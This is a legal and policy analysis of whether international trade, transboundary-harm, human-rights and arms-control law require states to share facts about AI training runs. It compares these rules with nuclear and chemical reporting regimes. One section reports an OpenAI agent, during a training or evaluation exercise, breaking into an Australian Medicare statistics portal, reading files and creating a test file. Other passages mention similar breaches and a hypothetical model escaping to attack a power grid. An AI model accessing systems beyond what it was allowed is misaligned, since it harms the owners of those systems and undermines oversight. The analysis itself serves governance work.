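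A might still obtain the compute figure by bringing a WTO case. If A claimed that B licenses large runs by its own companies but refuses similar ones by A's companies, the panel might ask B how much compute the licensed runs used, so that it could compare their treatment. In *Canada–Aircraft* (1999), the Appellate Body held that Canada had a duty to answer a panel's questions about the financing of an aircraft sale, and that a panel could draw an unfavourable conclusion from a refusal. The panel could protect the figure from publication, but A's lawyers would probably see it. The runs would probably have finished long before then.

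Enforcement is also weak for the answers B clearly owes. Only governments can bring WTO cases, and the Appellate Body has not had enough members to hear appeals since December 2019. A government that loses before a panel can therefore leave the case unresolved by appealing, unless the two countries have agreed on another appeal procedure.

### Grounds for withholding an answer

Even if Article III did cover training runs, Article III *bis* would let governments withhold most of the valuable details. A member does not have to provide confidential information if disclosure would impede law enforcement, otherwise be contrary to the public interest, or prejudice the legitimate commercial interests of particular companies. This exception covers only information that is still confidential, so a government could withhold, for example, the start date of an unannounced run but not a compute figure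 that the company had already put on its website.

Article III *bis* removes any duty to disclose but does not forbid disclosure, so the GATS would not stop B from giving A the example company's compute figure. B's own law might prevent it. Article 78 of the AI Act, for example, would do so if an EU regulator held the figure and had no confidentiality arrangement with A.

Article X:1 of the GATT has almost identical wording, but there it qualifies only the duty to publish, while Article III *bis* qualifies the whole of the GATS. The TBT Agreement goes further by requiring officials who test a foreign product for compliance to protect its maker's confidential information as well as they would protect a domestic company's. A government that passed a foreign developer's test files to a third country could therefore break trade law.

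The security exceptions are broader still. Under Article XIV *bis* of the GATS, in the WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, a member may withhold information if "it considers" disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. Article XXI of the GATT and Article 10.8 of the TBT Agreement contain similar exceptions.

The words "it considers" leave the judgement largely to the government that holds the information. Article XIV *bis* also excuses certain actions a government takes to protect its security, but only in listed circumstances, such as war or another international emergency. In *Russia–Traffic in Transit* (2019), a panel interpreting the equivalent GATT rule held that it could check whether such circumstances existed. The exception for withholding information has no such list, so a panel would have much less to check and might be able to ask only whether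 the government was acting in good faith.

A government doesn't have to record that it has used this exception. It must inform the Council for Trade in Services of security actions as fully as possible, but this duty doesn't cover information it has withheld. B could decline to say where a cluster is located, but it could hardly use the exception to withhold its threshold, because every developer in the country would need to know it.

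These exceptions would also be a problem for any attempt to bring training runs under the GATS by amending Article III. A security objection would be most credible for the runs governments would most want to know about, those with military uses or dangerous capabilities.

### What governments have asked about AI laws

The EU notified its draft AI Act to the TBT Committee on 11 November 2021, about seven months after the Commission proposed it. According to Azevedo, the notification listed the law's aims as preventing deceptive practices, protecting consumers, protecting health and safety, setting quality requirements and harmonising rules.

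China responded in March 2022 with a "specific trade concern", the committee's name for a complaint by one member about another's measure. It asked the EU to narrow its definition of an AI system and to drop a provision that would give market surveillance authorities access to a system's source code. The EU replied that it had based the definition on the OECD's and wanted one that would still apply as technology changed. Officials could see source code only after a reasoned request, and only where they needed it to check a high-risk system.

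China asked more questions in November 2022 and during 2023 about the testing procedures and the size of the fines. The EU answered that it had modelled the fines on its data protection law.

The committee worked roughly as it should, in that another government saw the draft years before it became law and the EU had to explain itself. But the questions were about rules, and none that Azevedo describes concerned a particular company's model. Legislators added the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold and the duties on general-purpose models after the 2021 draft. China also used the committee to argue for less disclosure, since it wanted European officials to have no access to source code.

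The AI Act is one of many digital rules that governments have notified. Azevedo counts around 500 TBT notifications and 51 specific trade concerns on digital products, including drones, connected devices and medical software, by July 2024. She searched by keyword and sorted the results by hand, so both totals are approximate. The WTO's *New Specific Trade Concerns* (2023) records another Chinese complaint, about the EU's proposed cybersecurity rules for products with digital elements.

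Similar complaints about government measures arise under the GATS. Third World Network reports that at a 2026 meeting of the Council for Trade in Services, members raised concerns about Chinese and Vietnamese cybersecurity measures, Indian measures on mobile apps and two laws that the EU was preparing.

Academic work has mostly focused on whether AI laws restrict trade too much. *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT* (2024) examines the AI Act's bans on certain AI systems and finds that they could conflict with both agreements. *Trading with Intelligence* (2025), a report by WTO staff, discusses differences between national AI rules. It describes a role for the WTO in bringing those rules closer together and preventing trade disputes, neither of which requires knowing who is training which models.

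### Bans on demanding source code

Some newer trade agreements limit the demands a government can make of foreign software companies, including demands for source code. Source code is the text of a program as engineers write it, and companies worry that a government might pass it to local competitors. In a training run, it includes the programs that prepare the data, distribute the work across the chips and adjust the parameters.

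The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA) has one of the stronger bans on requiring access to source code. Under Article 19.16, a government may not make access to source code, or to algorithms expressed in it, a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using software owned by a person from another member country. A regulator or court may still demand the code for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case, provided it guards against unauthorised disclosure.

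Suppose an American company trains the example model and wants to sell access to it in Canada. Canada could require the company to report the 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP it used, its training dates and its number of chips, because none of these is source code. Canada could not require all American developers to hand over their training programs before selling a model. But if the company's compute figure looked too low, a Canadian regulator could open an investigation and ask for the program that counted the operations.

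It is less clear whether a model's weights count as source code. They probably don't, because a training program produces them rather than an engineer. A company might still argue that they serve the same purpose as source code, since they determine how the model behaves. A detailed account of the training method could raise a similar problem under the USMCA, because it might reveal an algorithm expressed in the company's source code.

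The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), whose members include Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom, has a narrower ban on demands for source code. Article 14.17 protects only mass-market software and products that contain it, and excludes software for critical infrastructure. It might cover a popular chatbot but would not cover a model built for one electricity company. The article doesn't mention algorithms. It also lacks the USMCA's express exception for investigations, so a regulator that wanted a Japanese developer's training code might have to rely on the CPTPP's general exceptions. These are based on Article XIV of the GATS, which allows measures necessary to enforce otherwise lawful rules, including safety rules.

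In their 2020 trade deal, the EU and the United Kingdom agreed to a ban on requiring access to source code, with exceptions for courts, competition authorities and regulators who protect the safety of users online. This could matter under the AI Act, because the Commission may ask for source code when it evaluates a general-purpose model. If the developer were British, the request would have to fit one of those exceptions or the deal's wider exceptions for public policy and security.

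Bans on requiring companies to disclose source code therefore leave room for nearly all the disclosures that Belfield proposes, but they make those disclosures harder to check. An official who could see a company's reported total but not the program behind it would struggle to tell whether the company had left out its reinforcement learning. The USMCA allows officials to inspect the code in a specific investigation, but it prevents Canada from making such inspection a routine condition of sale for American companies.

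Azevedo reports that five trade agreements mentioned AI directly by October 2024, four of them digital economy agreements and one a free trade agreement. Most encourage governments to cooperate on frameworks for safe and trustworthy AI. The agreement between the United Kingdom and Singapore is the most detailed, with provisions on technical standards, algorithmic transparency and joint testing. Two governments could discuss training runs under such provisions, but a promise to cooperate on frameworks does not oblige them to hand over a company's figures.

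The WTO's own negotiations on electronic commerce have produced less. The United States withdrew its support for rules on source code and cross-border data flows in October 2023, and the text that negotiators settled on 26 July 2024 omits both subjects. It was published on behalf of most participants, but not the United States, Brazil, Indonesia, Türkiye and five others, which were still consulting at home. The text can be added to the WTO's rules only if every member agrees, and India and others objected when supporters asked for this in early 2025. The participants could instead apply it among themselves, but this would give governments no new right to information about training runs, because the text covers matters such as electronic contracts, online payments and spam.

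## Must a state warn other states about a dangerous training run?

The law on cross-border harm covers dangerous activities on a state's territory whether the government or a private company carries them out. Unlike world trade rules, it therefore does not treat a training run as the company's own business. Under customary international law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they consider them binding, a state must take reasonable care to stop dangerous activities on its territory from causing significant harm in other countries. Lawyers call this standard "due diligence". For some activities, it includes assessing the risk in advance and notifying and consulting the states that might be harmed.

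A government that knew a training run was about to endanger another country would probably have to warn that country. But a run like the 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP example probably would not require notice, because the duty to notify depends on a foreseeable risk of serious harm, not on the size of the activity.

### Four cases on warning and prevention

The duty to warn goes back to *Corfu Channel* (1949). In October 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) held that Albania should have warned the ships. It did not find that Albania had laid the mines, but inferred from the circumstances, including Albania's close watch on the strait, that Albania must have known about them. The Court based the duty partly on "elementary considerations of humanity" and partly on every state's duty not to knowingly let others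 use its territory to violate the rights of other states. This reasoning isn't limited to pollution or to neighbours, but it applies only when a state knows of the danger, and the Court said that control of territory does not prove knowledge by itself.

In *Pulp Mills* (2010), the ICJ held that general international law also requires an environmental impact assessment when a planned industrial activity may cause significant harm across a border, especially to a shared resource. Each state decides what the assessment contains. In that case, Uruguay had authorised two mills on a river it shares with Argentina without first giving the notice that a treaty between them required. The court held that Uruguay had broken its procedural duties, although Argentina had not proved unlawful pollution.

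In *Costa Rica v. Nicaragua* (2015), the ICJ held that a state must first check whether a planned activity carries a risk of significant cross-border harm. If it does, the state must carry out a full assessment, and if that confirms the risk, it must notify and consult the other country where this is needed to decide on preventive measures. Costa Rica broke the law by building a long road beside a border river without an assessment, even though Nicaragua could not prove significant harm. Nicaragua's dredging of the river posed no such risk, so Nicaragua did not have to carry out a full assessment or notify Costa Rica.

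The ICJ's advisory opinion on climate change (2025) applied the duty of prevention to the whole climate system, where emissions from many sources mix and the harm is not confined to one neighbour. The court held that a state can be responsible for failing to regulate private companies' emissions, and it listed notification and consultation among the elements of due diligence. The opinion is not binding on states and concerned the environment, but it weakens the argument that the duty applies only when a danger runs from one country to an identifiable neighbour.

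### The 2001 articles

The most detailed statement of these duties is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001). The Commission is a UN body of lawyers who write down existing custom and propose improvements to it. Pemmaraju, who guided the Commission's work on the articles, writes in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2023) that the UN General Assembly only "took note" of them. The United Nations' *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* (2015) lists no treaty based on them. The articles therefore bind states only where they restate custom.

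| Article | What it asks of a state | Is it custom? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Take all appropriate measures to prevent significant cross-border harm, or at least minimise the risk | Yes |
| 7 | Assess the possible harm before authorising the activity | Yes in outline, since *Pulp Mills* |
| 8 | Notify states likely to be affected, send the assessment and its technical basis, and wait up to six months for a reply | Notice is, once an assessment confirms the risk; the six-month wait probably isn't |
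| 9 | Consult on preventive measures, without giving the other state a veto | Yes in outline |
| 11 | Give reasons to a state that thinks it should have received notice, and consult it | Uncertain |
| 12 | Exchange relevant information while the activity continues | The general duty to cooperate is; the details are less settled |
| 14 | Share as much as possible when withholding security information or industrial secrets | Uncertain, though treaties often contain similar exceptions |
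| 17 | Notify states likely to be affected by an emergency without delay, with all available information | Widely accepted, at least for environmental emergencies |

In *Silala* (2022), a dispute between Chile and Bolivia over a river, the ICJ confirmed that customary international law requires states to give notice of plans that pose a risk of significant harm. It found that a broader treaty rule on exchanging information about the possible effects of planned measures was not part of customary law. A government that wanted routine figures on every large training run would also have difficulty basing that demand on customary law.

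### Is harm through software "physical"?

The articles cover only activities that risk causing significant harm "through their physical consequences". The International Law Commission chose these words to exclude harm from monetary, social and economic policies. According to its commentary, the activity must itself have a physical quality, and the consequences must flow from that quality. A weapons stockpile is covered if its explosives could blow up by accident, but not merely because someone may fire the weapons in a war.

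Another country would want a warning about a training run because of the danger from what the model can do, not because of physical effects such as the heat and heavy power use of 20,000 chips. On the Commission's reasoning, the chance that someone will later use the model as a weapon is not enough to require a warning. A model that broke out of its test environment and attacked a foreign power grid would be closer to the exploding depot, because the accident would come from the activity itself.

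One objection is that explosives do damage through their material properties, whereas a model sends signals that other machines act on. If electrical signals were enough, the articles would also cover an electronic order that crashed a foreign stock market, which the Commission seems to have meant to exclude. The most defensible reading is probably that the articles cover signals that have physical consequences, such as an attack that cuts off a hospital's electricity and kills patients, but not signals that only copy files. No court has decided the point.

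### Can anyone foresee the risk before training?

Article 2 covers both a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm. The test is objective and depends on what a properly informed observer knew or should have known at the time, so a developer's optimism is not a defence.

That observer could learn little from compute alone. Llama 3.1 405B used nearly as much compute as the example run, and no known disaster has followed its release. An honest assessment before the example run would probably find no specific danger to another country, and Article 8 requires no notice without such a finding.

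Suppose that in the longer example the company finishes the first stage, pre-training, on day 69, finds that the model can break into well-defended networks, and plans a second stage of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of reinforcement learning on hacking tasks. According to the Commission's commentary, the articles continue to apply throughout an activity, and something safe at the start can become dangerous later. Article 6 also requires fresh authorisation for a major change. The case for warning other states would therefore be much stronger on about day 70 than on day 1.

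The government might not know about the test results, because none of the American laws in force requires the company to send them before it continues training. That ignorance may not fully excuse the government. Due diligence includes reasonable efforts to find out about dangerous activities, and the Commission cites the *Alabama* arbitration of 1872, which concerned a Confederate warship built in Britain during the American Civil War. Britain argued for a standard based on the care that governments ordinarily take at home. The tribunal criticised Britain for overlooking a neutral state's duty to amend laws that were too weak, and the United States won. Another country could use the same argument against the United States, though it would still have to show that the danger was foreseeable and serious enough.

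### Whom to notify, and what to tell them

The Commission expected most activities to involve "a few States", such as those downstream of a factory, but a model that can attack computers over the internet could affect almost any country. Article 8 would then require a government to notify nearly every other state, perhaps through an international organisation, as the commentary allows when exchanges of information concern many states. If the government learned only later that a particular country was at risk, it would have to notify that country within a reasonable time.

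Article 8 sets no fixed list of contents, but the state must send its risk assessment and the available technical information behind it, including raw data and analysis. For the second stage of the example, this would almost certainly include the hacking results. It would probably include the dates too, since other governments would need to know when to prepare. The compute figure would matter if the assessors had used it to predict how capable the model would become, and the training data would matter if, for instance, it included stolen passwords or computer viruses. Location would be essential in a notice about a chemical plant near a border, but the cluster's location would rarely help anyone prepare for an online attack. The notice for this training run would therefore be almost the opposite of the compute-based one that the EU requires.

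The articles' timetable also suits slower projects. If the company fixed its plan two weeks before training and the government notified other states that day, the six months for replies would end around day 168 of training, after even the 156-day two-stage run had finished. The government would have to delay the run or notify them much earlier, when the company had only a rough plan. The articles are also written for governments that authorise dangerous activities, but no American law requires a licence for a training run.

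Under Article 14, the state could withhold information that is vital to its national security or to protecting industrial secrets, or that concerns intellectual property. This exception is narrower than the security exception in the GATS, and the state must still provide as much information as it can in good faith. For example, it might describe which kinds of system the model could attack but leave out the training method and the cluster's defences.

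Under Article 11, a country that had received no notice could ask the other state to reconsider, giving documented reasons to believe that the activity might cause it significant harm. According to the commentary, a "vague and unsubstantiated apprehension" is not enough. Satellite pictures of a large cluster would probably not meet this standard, but a published safety report on an earlier version of the model might. The other state would then have to notify the country or explain its refusal. If the two entered consultations, the other state might have to suspend the run for a reasonable period where appropriate.

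### The case for a wider duty

Some lawyers think states already owe each other more than this. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue that states must regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They rely on the precautionary principle, which they consider a general principle of international law. Under this principle, scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying measures against serious or irreversible harm. They argue that the principle, combined with the human right to life, obliges states to act before anyone can say how likely the danger is.

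This argument avoids some difficulties with the 2001 articles, because the right to life does not depend on whether a threat travels through physical means. The climate opinion, issued four months later, also supports it by including a precautionary approach in due diligence. But Druzin and colleagues argue for a duty to regulate, which a government could fulfil through domestic safety rules without telling other states about any run. They also accept that lawyers still debate the exact content of the precautionary principle. The American legal scholar Daniel Bodansky argued in 1991 that the principle was too vague to serve as a regulatory standard, because it does not specify how much caution to take. In *Pulp Mills*, the ICJ accepted that precaution could help interpret a treaty but refused to reverse the burden of proof.

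Scholars and governments have a similar disagreement about cyberattacks. Michael Schmitt's *In Defense of Due Diligence in Cyberspace* (2015) argues that states must not knowingly let hackers use their territory to cause serious harm abroad. France and the Netherlands accept such a duty. Eric Talbot Jensen and Sean Watts warn in *A Cyber Duty of Due Diligence* (2017) that the duty could make conflicts worse, because victims might retaliate against governments that had merely failed to stop private hackers. The British government said in 2021 that there was not yet enough state practice to establish a specific customary rule.

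Supporters of the duty have the better reading of *Corfu Channel*, since the Court's reasoning does not depend on the danger being a mine. But their position would not require a state to give notice of an ordinary training run. Most of the experts who worked with Schmitt on the *Tallinn Manual* (2017), a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, rejected a general duty to take preventive measures before a specific threat appears.

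### Warnings after an accident

Several treaties avoid arguments about foreseeability by requiring notice only once something has gone wrong. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union announced nothing for two days, and Swedish workers detected the radiation first. States adopted a convention on nuclear accidents that September. It entered into force on 27 October, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's circular *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986).

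The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) covers accidents at listed facilities and in listed activities, including private ones. The duty to notify applies if radioactive material escapes or is likely to, and the release has crossed or may cross a border and could matter for another state's radiological safety. The state must notify affected states and the International Atomic Energy Agency "forthwith" of the accident's nature, time and, where appropriate, exact location. It must then promptly share what it knows about the facility or activity, the cause, the release and how the release is likely to develop. It must also answer affected states' further questions promptly, as far as is reasonably practicable. Each state must have a contact point available at all times.

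A rule copied from the 1986 nuclear accident convention would not require a state to disclose a training run that went smoothly, just as the convention does not require notice when a reactor starts up. After an accident, other governments could learn which run was involved, when the model escaped and whether it was still active. The state would have to share only data "then available" to it, so the developer would first need to tell its own government. The 1986 convention covers only nuclear facilities and activities. International rules on health emergencies also rely on prompt notice, and the United States and China announced an AI-incident channel in September 2026.

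### The Medicare portal

In 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in parliament, puts the access at around 4 to 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave the date as 18 June. The dates probably differ because it was still 18 June in the United States.

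OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August, during a review of its past training and evaluation runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, 83 days after the access and at least 29 days after documenting the incident. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, and the agency's security staff found it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office did not learn of the incident until nine days after the email. OpenAI was slow to notify, but Australia also lacked the kind of contact point the nuclear convention requires.

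According to OpenAI's email, the agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* says the incident happened during a "training exercise" but also calls it an evaluation, so it is unclear whether the agent's parameters were being updated at the time. If they were, the agent accessed a foreign government's server during the training run, before the model's release.

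The United States probably did not break an international duty. Under the 2001 articles, significant harm means a real detrimental effect on matters such as health, industry or property, and the known effects on the portal seem too small. Reading files also does not fit the term "physical consequences" well. No public evidence shows that Washington knew about the access before Australia did, so a claim based on *Corfu Channel* would be difficult. The breach would also have been harder to foresee in June than later in the summer, because the attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's disclosure of three similar breaches came in July. If an agent did serious damage abroad now, the American government would find it hard to argue that the danger was unforeseeable.

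OpenAI's email was a company's report to a foreign agency, not a notice from one state to another. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australia also complained directly to the company, expressing "extreme concern" to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and that Albanese was deeply disappointed by the delay. Information Age adds that the incident has given the government more reason to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. Such a law could require foreign developers to report directly to the Australian government, which would not need to prove that the United States had failed in its duties.

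### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature in September 2024. Article 25 comes closest to a duty between states to share facts about a training run. It requires parties, "as appropriate", to exchange relevant and useful information about AI that may significantly affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The duty covers information about risks that have arisen in research and in the private sector, despite the convention's general exemption for research.

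Suppose Canada and Japan were both parties, and tests on a model still in training in Canada showed that it could manipulate elections. Japan could argue that Canada should share the results. But "as appropriate" gives Canada a lot of discretion, and the convention does not mention compute, dates or a deadline. Canada would not have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests. Parties must also report periodically to a conference, but these reports cover the measures governments take to carry out the convention, not individual runs.

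The convention is not yet in force. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), which summarises an analysis by the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, says that entry into force requires five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. Only the EU has ratified it, on 15 May 2026, and the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe.

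Portfolio notes that a state that has signed the treaty but not yet ratified it must still not defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The United States might break that rule by deliberately helping a company use AI to suppress a free press, but hardly by declining to tell Canada about the example run.

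## How do nuclear, chemical and missile agreements obtain comparable facts?

Arms control treaties go further than trade law or the law on cross-border harm, because they require states to report routinely on particular factories, reactors and missile launches. Private companies own many of the factories and reactors, and they give the facts to their own government, which passes them on. No arms control treaty covers AI training, but those who drafted the existing treaties had to decide how early to require notice and how much detail they could demand without exposing military or trade secrets.

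### Nuclear plants and Code 3.1

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) requires members without nuclear weapons to accept "comprehensive safeguards" from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Each of these states declares all its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it, whoever owns them, and inspectors check the declarations. A companion document, the Subsidiary Arrangements, sets the deadlines, and its Code 3.1 covers design information, including a plant's purpose, location, capacity and layout.

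Under the original code, a state normally had to send a plant's design information at least 180 days before the plant was due to receive nuclear material for the first time. Nuclear plants take years to build, so a government could lawfully finish most of the construction before it told anyone. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret enrichment programme. The agency's Board of Governors then approved several reforms between 1991 and 1993, including the earlier provision of design information (IAEA, 2013).

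The IAEA's *Subsidiary Arrangement* (2017), a model text for states to sign, sets out the timetable for reporting a new nuclear plant under "modified Code 3.1". A state sends preliminary information as soon as anyone decides to build the plant or authorises construction, whichever comes first. It sends a completed questionnaire at least 180 days before construction starts, and another, based on the plant as built, at least 180 days before nuclear material arrives. It must also report any later decision to make a significant change to the plant.

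Once the plant is running, the state reports changes in its stock of nuclear material within 30 days of the end of each month. It gives two weeks' notice before preparing a large export for shipment, and reports a serious loss within 72 hours. If the IAEA asks the state to clarify an accounting report, the state has 30 days to reply.

Governments use national law to obtain the facts from companies. American rules reproduced by FindLaw require nuclear licensees to tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) about certain modifications at least 180 days before work starts, mostly on IAEA forms. Draft regulations from the UK government (2026) would require an operator that repurposes a plant to send the national regulator preliminary information as soon as it decides to do so, and the full design 200 days before work starts. The extra 20 days would presumably give officials time to check the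 information before an international deadline.

The United States and China, which train the largest AI models, are among the countries that nuclear safeguards bind least. Both are nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT, as are three others, so neither has a duty to accept comprehensive safeguards. The United States has offered many of its civilian plants for inspection, and the IAEA chooses among them. Under the NRC's *Subsidiary Arrangements Code 3.1*, the completed questionnaire is due 45 days after the IAEA picks a plant.

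States mark confidential information when they send it, and inspectors can examine some design documents on the state's premises without taking copies. Under the model text, the IAEA may publish approximate totals of nuclear material and a list of facilities with their locations and capacities. Other governments have no general right to read the rest of what a state submits, so they depend on the agency's conclusions and on its reports to the Board when something is wrong.

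### Iran's dispute over early notice

Iran accepted modified Code 3.1 in February 2003, but in March 2007 it announced that it would return to the older 180-day rule. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026), Iran then withheld design information about two reactors, and in September 2009 it disclosed that it had been building an enrichment plant at Fordow. It argued that under the 180-day rule it had not been late.

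This argument conflicts with Article 39 of Iran's safeguards agreement, which allows changes to the arrangements only if both sides agree. In March 2009 the IAEA's legal adviser considered Iran's refusal to supply the reactor designs inconsistent with the arrangements, but found it "difficult to conclude" that the refusal in itself breached the safeguards agreement. The Board criticised Iran over Fordow that November but did not formally find it in non-compliance.

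Fordow also exposed a weakness in any duty that begins with a decision, because outsiders must find out when the decision was made. The IAEA asked Iran for the date of its decision, but by November 2015 the agency still had not received all the information it wanted.

Iran resumed applying the modified code in January 2016, under its nuclear deal with six world powers, and stopped in February 2021. The IAEA (2022) reminded Iran that the safeguards agreement contained no mechanism for suspending the code. In a letter of 12 June 2025, Iran told the agency that it intended to set up a new enrichment plant at Isfahan and offered to show inspectors the design at the site. The inspectors planned to visit on 13 June but cancelled when Israel began attacking Iran that day. A year later, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the agency did not know exactly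 where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. If Iran had sent preliminary information when it decided to build the plant, the agency would probably have known at least its location.

The IAEA describes Iran as the only state with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive agreement that does not apply the modified code. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that the Board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for non-compliance in September 2026. The Board had based its formal finding of June 2025 on possible undeclared nuclear material, a much graver matter than late design information.

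### The nuclear deadlines applied to a training run

Building or reserving a cluster is the closest equivalent to building a nuclear plant, and starting the computation is the closest equivalent to the arrival of nuclear material. The table applies both versions of Code 3.1 to the 69-day example run of 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, using Erben and colleagues' planning timetable.

| Event that requires notice | Nuclear equivalent | Day of the example run | What the developer could report |
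|---|---|---|---|
| Company decides to build or reserve the cluster | Decision to build a plant (modified code) | About −365 to −90 | The most computing power it could use |
| A fixed period before the run | 180 days before material arrives (original code) | −180 | A rough guess at the compute |
| Company commits chips to this run | None | About −14 | Total compute, with some confidence |
| Run starts | Material arrives | 0 | Compute, configuration and data |

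The modified code gives years more warning than the original for a nuclear plant, but it would not always do so for a training run. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites a frontier data centre that took about four months to build. If training started there as soon as the building was ready, a 180-day rule would require notice about two months before construction began, possibly before the company had decided to build. A fixed notice period may therefore be impossible to meet, while a deadline tied to the decision to build adjusts to the speed of the project.

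Knowing about a cluster is less useful than knowing about an enrichment plant, because a cluster has many more possible uses. A company can use the same 20,000 chips to train one large model, train ten small ones or answer customers' questions, and it can switch between these uses in an afternoon. Officials would therefore need a second notice when the company committed the chips to a particular run. The American proposal of 2024 included both notices.

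Monthly accounts would be too slow to replace that second notice. Suppose the example run began on 1 March and the developer had to report each month's computing within 30 days of the month's end, as states do for nuclear material. The first report would be due on 30 April, day 60 of the 69. Such accounts are better for finding discrepancies afterwards than for giving warning.

### Research and access under the Additional Protocol

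Comprehensive safeguards focus on nuclear material, so they reveal little about a country that is still doing research or building equipment. In May 1997 the IAEA's Board approved a model Additional Protocol, which states can add to their safeguards agreements. About 140 have done so.

Under the protocol, a state must describe research on the nuclear fuel cycle that it funds or controls, even if the research uses no nuclear material, and say where it takes place. For private research on sensitive subjects such as enrichment, the state must make "every reasonable effort" to obtain the same information. It must also declare factories that make certain equipment, including centrifuge parts, and its general plans for the fuel cycle over the next ten years. The state updates most of this by 15 May each year. A comparable AI declaration would cover activities that a compute threshold misses, namely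 chip production, planned clusters and the small scaling experiments that come before a large run.

The IAEA can ask the state to explain or expand on anything unclear in its declaration. Under the protocol's rules, reproduced in IAEA guidance, the agency may not check declarations "mechanistically or systematically". It can visit some locations selectively to make sure they have no undeclared activity, and others only to resolve a question or an inconsistency. It usually has to give at least 24 hours' notice. This compromise allowed states to declare a great deal without accepting inspectors everywhere they had mentioned.

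A state can also insist on "managed access" to protect commercial secrets or information that would help someone build a bomb. Inspectors might be allowed to take samples from the floor of a centrifuge hall but not to look inside the machines. The restrictions must not prevent them from establishing that there is no undeclared material. For a data centre, the equivalent might be to let an inspector count the chips and read the electricity meters but not see the model's parameters.

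The protocol binds only states that accept it. Iran signed it in 2003 but never ratified it, and stopped applying it in February 2021. The IAEA says that until Iran resumes, the agency cannot give credible assurance that Iran has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

### Private chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a closer model for AI in one respect, because it covers a huge private industry that makes ordinary goods with dangerous ingredients. Manufacturers use phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War, to make plastics, and thiodiglycol can be used to make either ballpoint ink or mustard gas.

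The Chemical Weapons Convention sets lower reporting thresholds for more dangerous chemicals. A company reports to its national authority, which declares the plant to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). In the United States, companies report to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which also proposed quarterly reports on AI training runs in 2024.

| Chemical | Declaration required above (per year) | Routine inspection possible above |
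|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: nerve agents such as sarin, made for research or medicine | 100 g | All declared facilities |
| Schedule 2: BZ, an incapacitating agent | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2: two other toxic chemicals, including the nerve agent amiton | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2: ingredients such as thiodiglycol | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3: mass-market chemicals such as phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
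| Other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes per site, or 30 tonnes if a plant makes one that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

For most of these chemicals, the threshold above which a plant is subject to routine inspections is much higher than the threshold above which the state must declare it. An AI rule could likewise require a short declaration for training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP and reserve close examination for those above 10²⁶.

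The convention also requires forecasts. For Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, a state declares next year's planned activities at least 60 days before the year begins, and the past year's actual activities within 90 days after it ends. If a company plans an additional activity after the annual forecast, the state must declare it at least five days before it starts. For example, if a plant planned to make five tonnes of thiodiglycol in March 2027, the state would have to declare this by 2 November 2026, including the quantity, the purpose and the expected period of production. If the company decided on the production only in February, the five-day rule would apply.

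This combination suits training runs rather well. Under the American proposal, a company that settled its plans just after a quarterly deadline could have been halfway through a run before it had to give notice. Under a five-day rule, a developer that settled its plans two weeks ahead would have to give notice five days before training began.

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that doubts another's compliance can ask it directly for clarification, and the other must answer within ten days with enough information to resolve the doubt. The request can also go through the OPCW's Executive Council, which must forward it within 24 hours and pass on the answer within 24 hours of receiving it. If the doubt remains after 60 days, the state that raised it can ask for a special session of all the parties. A state can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in the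 other country at very short notice, although no state has ever done so.

If training runs came under a rule like Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, Canada could ask the United States about one company's cluster and expect an answer within ten days, though the answer might not be helpful. In October 2021, 45 states used Article IX to ask Russia about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Russia replied within days, mostly with questions of its own.

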